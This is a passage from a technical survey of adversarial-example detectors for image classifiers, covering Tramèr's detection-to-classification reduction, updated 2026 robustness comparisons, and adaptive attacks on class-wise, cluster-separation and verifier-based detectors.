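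Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as approximations of the worst case. He leaves out papers that report only an ROC-AUC, which doesn't give a usable bound. The approximation matters because a detection rate on FGSM examples describes only one distribution of inputs. The search in the proof also passes through inputs that FGSM would never produce, and the detector may accept some of those with wrong labels. The check therefore applies when a developer claims robustness against attacks in general, but it doesn't contradict a claim only to detect FGSM examples.

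Passing the check also doesn't prove that a detector is robust. The noisy-logit test of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann was one of the two detectors that passed, with at least 66% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 79% for the matching classifier. But Hosseini and colleagues had already found an attack that evaded it.

### The same comparison with 2026 figures

Robust classifiers have improved since 2021, so some claims that looked impossible then might now look ordinary. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. That model dates from 2024, classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies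 of 26% to 64% at 4/255.

These budgets differ from the ones needed, but their results give upper bounds on accuracy. A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one allows, so a model's accuracy at 10/255 can't exceed its accuracy at 8/255. Accuracy at 2/255 can't exceed clean accuracy, which is at most 95.23% for the robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard.

The table applies these limits to six of the L∞ claims. Besides detectors already described, it includes one by Ma and Liu (2019), which checks activations against patterns learned from clean images, and one by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), which uses a generative classifier. The Mahalanobis detector is from Lee and colleagues (2018).

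| Detector | Images | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 | Best classifier at half the budget, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns | CIFAR-10 | 96% at 4/255 | 85% | at most 95% |
| Noisy logits | CIFAR-10 | 66% at 8/255 | 79% | at least 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 81% at 20/255 | 59% | at most 74% |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10 | 80% at 26/255 | 44% | at most 74% |
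| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 76% at 10/255 | 30% | at most 64% |
| Activation patterns | ImageNet | 68% at 2/255 | 55% | at least 64% |

Four of the five claims that were out of reach in 2021 are still out of reach. The exception is probably the claim in the last row, because a model with 64% robust accuracy at 4/255 should do better at 1/255 and may well exceed 68%.

Some of the narrower gaps in Tramèr's list may also have closed. The density and dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues implied a robust accuracy of 43% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 1.35, where the best classifier had 36%. Since then, the best result at the L∞ budget of 8/255 has risen by about 9 points among models trained without extra photographs, and a similar gain at the L2 budget would close the gap. RobustBench doesn't show whether this has happened, because it tests CIFAR-10 models at an L2 budget of only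 0.5.

The converse theorem also suggests how much a detector could add. In 2021, the best models trained without extra photographs had a robust accuracy of about 65% at 8/255 and 79% at 4/255. A slow detector built from the 4/255 model would have a robust accuracy of 79% at 8/255. Allowing models to reject inputs could therefore have added about 14 points at 8/255 without any advance in classification, though it would have lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

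Certified defences suggest that practical detectors can achieve a gain of this kind. These defences have a proven lower limit on robust accuracy, so no attack within the stated perturbation budget can push accuracy below it. Tramèr compares a certified CIFAR-10 classifier that has 39% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 with a certified detector that has 37% at 8/255. When the budgets double to 8/255 and 16/255, the accuracies are 33% and 32%. In both comparisons, the detector covers twice the classifier's budget at nearly the same accuracy, and it runs efficiently. But these accuracies are much lower than those of the best uncertified models.

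### One detector for each class

Some researchers have trained detectors against attackers who know about them, as Metzen and colleagues did in 2017. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, the paper published as *GAT*, train a separate detector for each class. The detector for class k, written h_k, learns to accept real images of class k and reject images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them to be accepted. Its training minimises

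E_{x not in k} [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + E_{x in k} [ L(h_k(x), 1) ],

where L is the loss, 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject". The training is asymmetrical because the attacker alters only the images from other classes. An image attacked to look like a cat to the model therefore has to get past a detector that has practised on dogs, trucks and ships disguised as cats.

The detectors can be used in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. The generative version uses no separate classifier. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

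The detectors for CIFAR-10 were trained with 40-step PGD attacks at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The first two had ROC-AUCs of 0.92 and 0.96 against the training attack, and these fell by less than 0.01 when the attack took 500 steps. Altered images that fooled the generative version often showed visible features of the wrong class, which suggests that the detectors had learned something about what each class looks like.

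According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the defence's makers seemed to have done everything right. Their test was weak because, once the classifier had chosen a wrong class, their attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. Only the detector for the chosen class can reject the image, so the attack often used its perturbation budget on the wrong detector.

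The new attack targets one wrong class at a time. It first makes the classifier predict that class, then raises the score of that class's detector. It takes 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, the robust accuracy of the integrated version fell from 30% to 11%, and that of the generative version from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps and adding ten random restarts lowered robust accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

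The generative version therefore kept some robustness, unlike most of the detectors retested in 2017. But 37% is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves. The original PGD-trained classifier from 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44% on RobustBench at the same budget, without rejecting any inputs.

### Separating clusters of adversarial examples

*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020) examined the outputs of a network's last layer on MNIST. Adversarial examples labelled as a given digit formed clusters that overlapped the clusters of real images of that digit. Detectors that measure distance from clean images can't separate overlapping clusters, so the researchers changed the network to separate them.

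Each class has a fixed centre in the output space, and adversarial examples have one additional centre. The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre, but rejects the image if it is too far from that centre. The rejection distance for each class is set to reject 1% of clean images. In every round of training, an attack tries to move images within the rejection distance of a wrong class's centre. Training then pulls successful attacks toward the adversarial centre and failed ones back toward the centre of their original class.

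This resembles the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues, but the attacks change as the network learns.

The researchers compared this detector with two adversarially trained classifiers that rejected images when their confidence was low. One used PGD training and the other used TRADES, a later variant. They also tested their own network without the additional centre. The table covers the CIFAR-10 images that each system labelled correctly and accepted before the attack. It gives the share of these images on which a detector-aware PGD attack succeeded. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

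| Budget | Separate clusters | No adversarial centre | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 40% | 55% | 44% | 40% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 61% | 89% | 80% | 82% |
| L2, 1.0 | 48% | 60% | 67% | 74% |
| L1, 50 | 72% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| L0, 20 | 53% | 60% | 53% | 64% |

At the perturbation budget used in training, the detector was no better than TRADES. Its average ROC-AUC, which covers all thresholds, was lower, at 0.69 against 0.91 for TRADES. It did better than the adversarially trained classifiers against larger budgets and other norms, where those classifiers got much worse. The two ordinary distance-based detectors in the comparison, which used local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance, failed on every image under the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks.

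The figures easily pass Tramèr's check. The network labels 84% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy with detection at 0.03 is about 50%. That implies a classifier with 50% robust accuracy at about 4/255, and existing classifiers do much better than that.

The attack might still have been too weak. In Joe and colleagues' description of training, it aims at the nearest wrong centre, so its target can change at every step. *On Adaptive Attacks* warns that switching targets makes attacks less efficient. Trying each wrong class in turn, as in the attack on the class-wise detectors, might raise the success rates.

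### Verifiers guided by activation signatures

In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second copy of the classifier as a verifier, using examples they build with activation signatures. A class's signature is a set of typical values for up to 256 activations in late layers. They choose the activations that best distinguish real members of the class from adversarial examples aimed at it.

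The signatures help produce difficult training examples. A seven-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 looks for an image that

- makes the classifier choose a given wrong class,
- makes the verifier lose the true label, and
- has activations that match the wrong class's signature.

The verifier then learns to label both these images and clean images correctly, and to match the classifier's probabilities on the clean images. The system doesn't need the signatures after training. Its anomaly score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's predicted label. Each class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images.

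More than half of the successful detector-aware L∞ attacks got past the verifier, as did nearly all the L2 attacks on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. Four simpler detectors let through 97% to 100% of attacks in the same L∞ setting. They used the highest class probability, a related score computed from all the logits, the Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on activations. Their ROC-AUCs on CIFAR-10 were about 0.03 or lower, so they scored nearly every attacked image as cleaner than a typical clean one.

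The signatures contributed little to this improvement. Without them, the share of PGD examples that evaded the verifier on CIFAR-10 fell from 57% to 51%, and the ROC-AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.83. However, they made the verifier more accurate on clean images. Without training on detector-aware attacks, 99.8% of examples evaded the verifier.

The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier, and the system rejects an image when the verifier gives too little support to the unprotected classifier's label. The unprotected classifier labels 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and about 57% of successful attacks on those images evade rejection, so the robust accuracy of the whole system is at most about 42%. An adversarially trained network of the same type, ResNet-18, has 52% robust accuracy on RobustBench at the same perturbation budget, without rejecting any images.

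The comparison favours the verifier in one respect, since each attack on it aimed at a single wrong class, while AutoAttack looks for any wrong label. But the verifier trained on only half of the training images. The system also correctly labels and accepts at least 88% of clean images, while that ResNet-18 labels 86% correctly.

### How far the reduction applies

The reduction covers only guarantees against every change within a budget, and many detectors provide less than that. The detector doesn't have to be perfect, because a system that is robust on 60% of images implies a classifier that is robust on 60%. But the reduction doesn't apply to a detector that catches 95% of one attack's output and has unknown performance on everything else.

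The proof also depends on the shape of the allowed changes. It fails for adversarial patches, which can alter one small region of a picture by any amount. Applying two small patches in opposite corners produces a change that no single small patch could make, so patch size does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Good patch detectors might therefore exist without implying anything about classifiers that withstand patches.

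A more serious objection is that the derived classifier may need an infeasible amount of computation. The theorem therefore can't rule out efficient robust detection even if efficient robust classification is impossible, so "as hard as" applies to the amount of data needed, not to running time. Tramèr's case for suspicion depends on the further claim that computation isn't what limits robust classifiers.

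Later progress makes that claim less certain. One network design on RobustBench reached 64.2% robust accuracy with 1 million synthetic training images and 70.7% with 50 million from better image generators. The leaderboard counts neither as using extra data, so at least part of the gain probably came from more computation. But that computation went into training, while the classifier in the proof only searches longer at run time. No known method yet gains comparable robustness from a longer search alone.

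A detector that can't stop every attack may still force attackers to make larger changes to an image. Yin and colleagues measured the average L2 change needed to evade detection at a 5% false rejection rate. On MNIST, their detector raised it to 5.65, from 3.68 for the best scheme in the 2017 retest. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 1.1 to 1.5. Spread evenly across the image, a change of 1.5 alters each pixel value by about 7 brightness units, compared with less than 1 for an unprotected model.

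This benefit is real, but the 2020 attack shows that the original tests overstated the robustness of these detectors, so attackers can probably succeed with smaller changes than those tests suggested. Adversarial training without a detector also forces attackers to make larger changes, which makes it the fairer baseline. The detectors add little to an attacker's computing time, since the stronger attack took 900 gradient steps per image.

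Finally, many attackers know less than the proof assumes. An attacker who knows a detector's design but not its parameters may struggle to find undetected adversarial examples, even if they exist within the budget. The reduction doesn't address this difficulty, because it concerns only which inputs exist. The relevant evidence comes from Carlini and Wagner's transfer tests, in which attacks usually carried over but some needed much larger changes. Joe and colleagues call the fully informed attacker unrealistic, but use one because it tests a defence more thoroughly. A defender who assumes a weaker attacker has to justify that assumption for the particular system, since a detector's score against fixed attacks can't be used to predict what future attackers will know.
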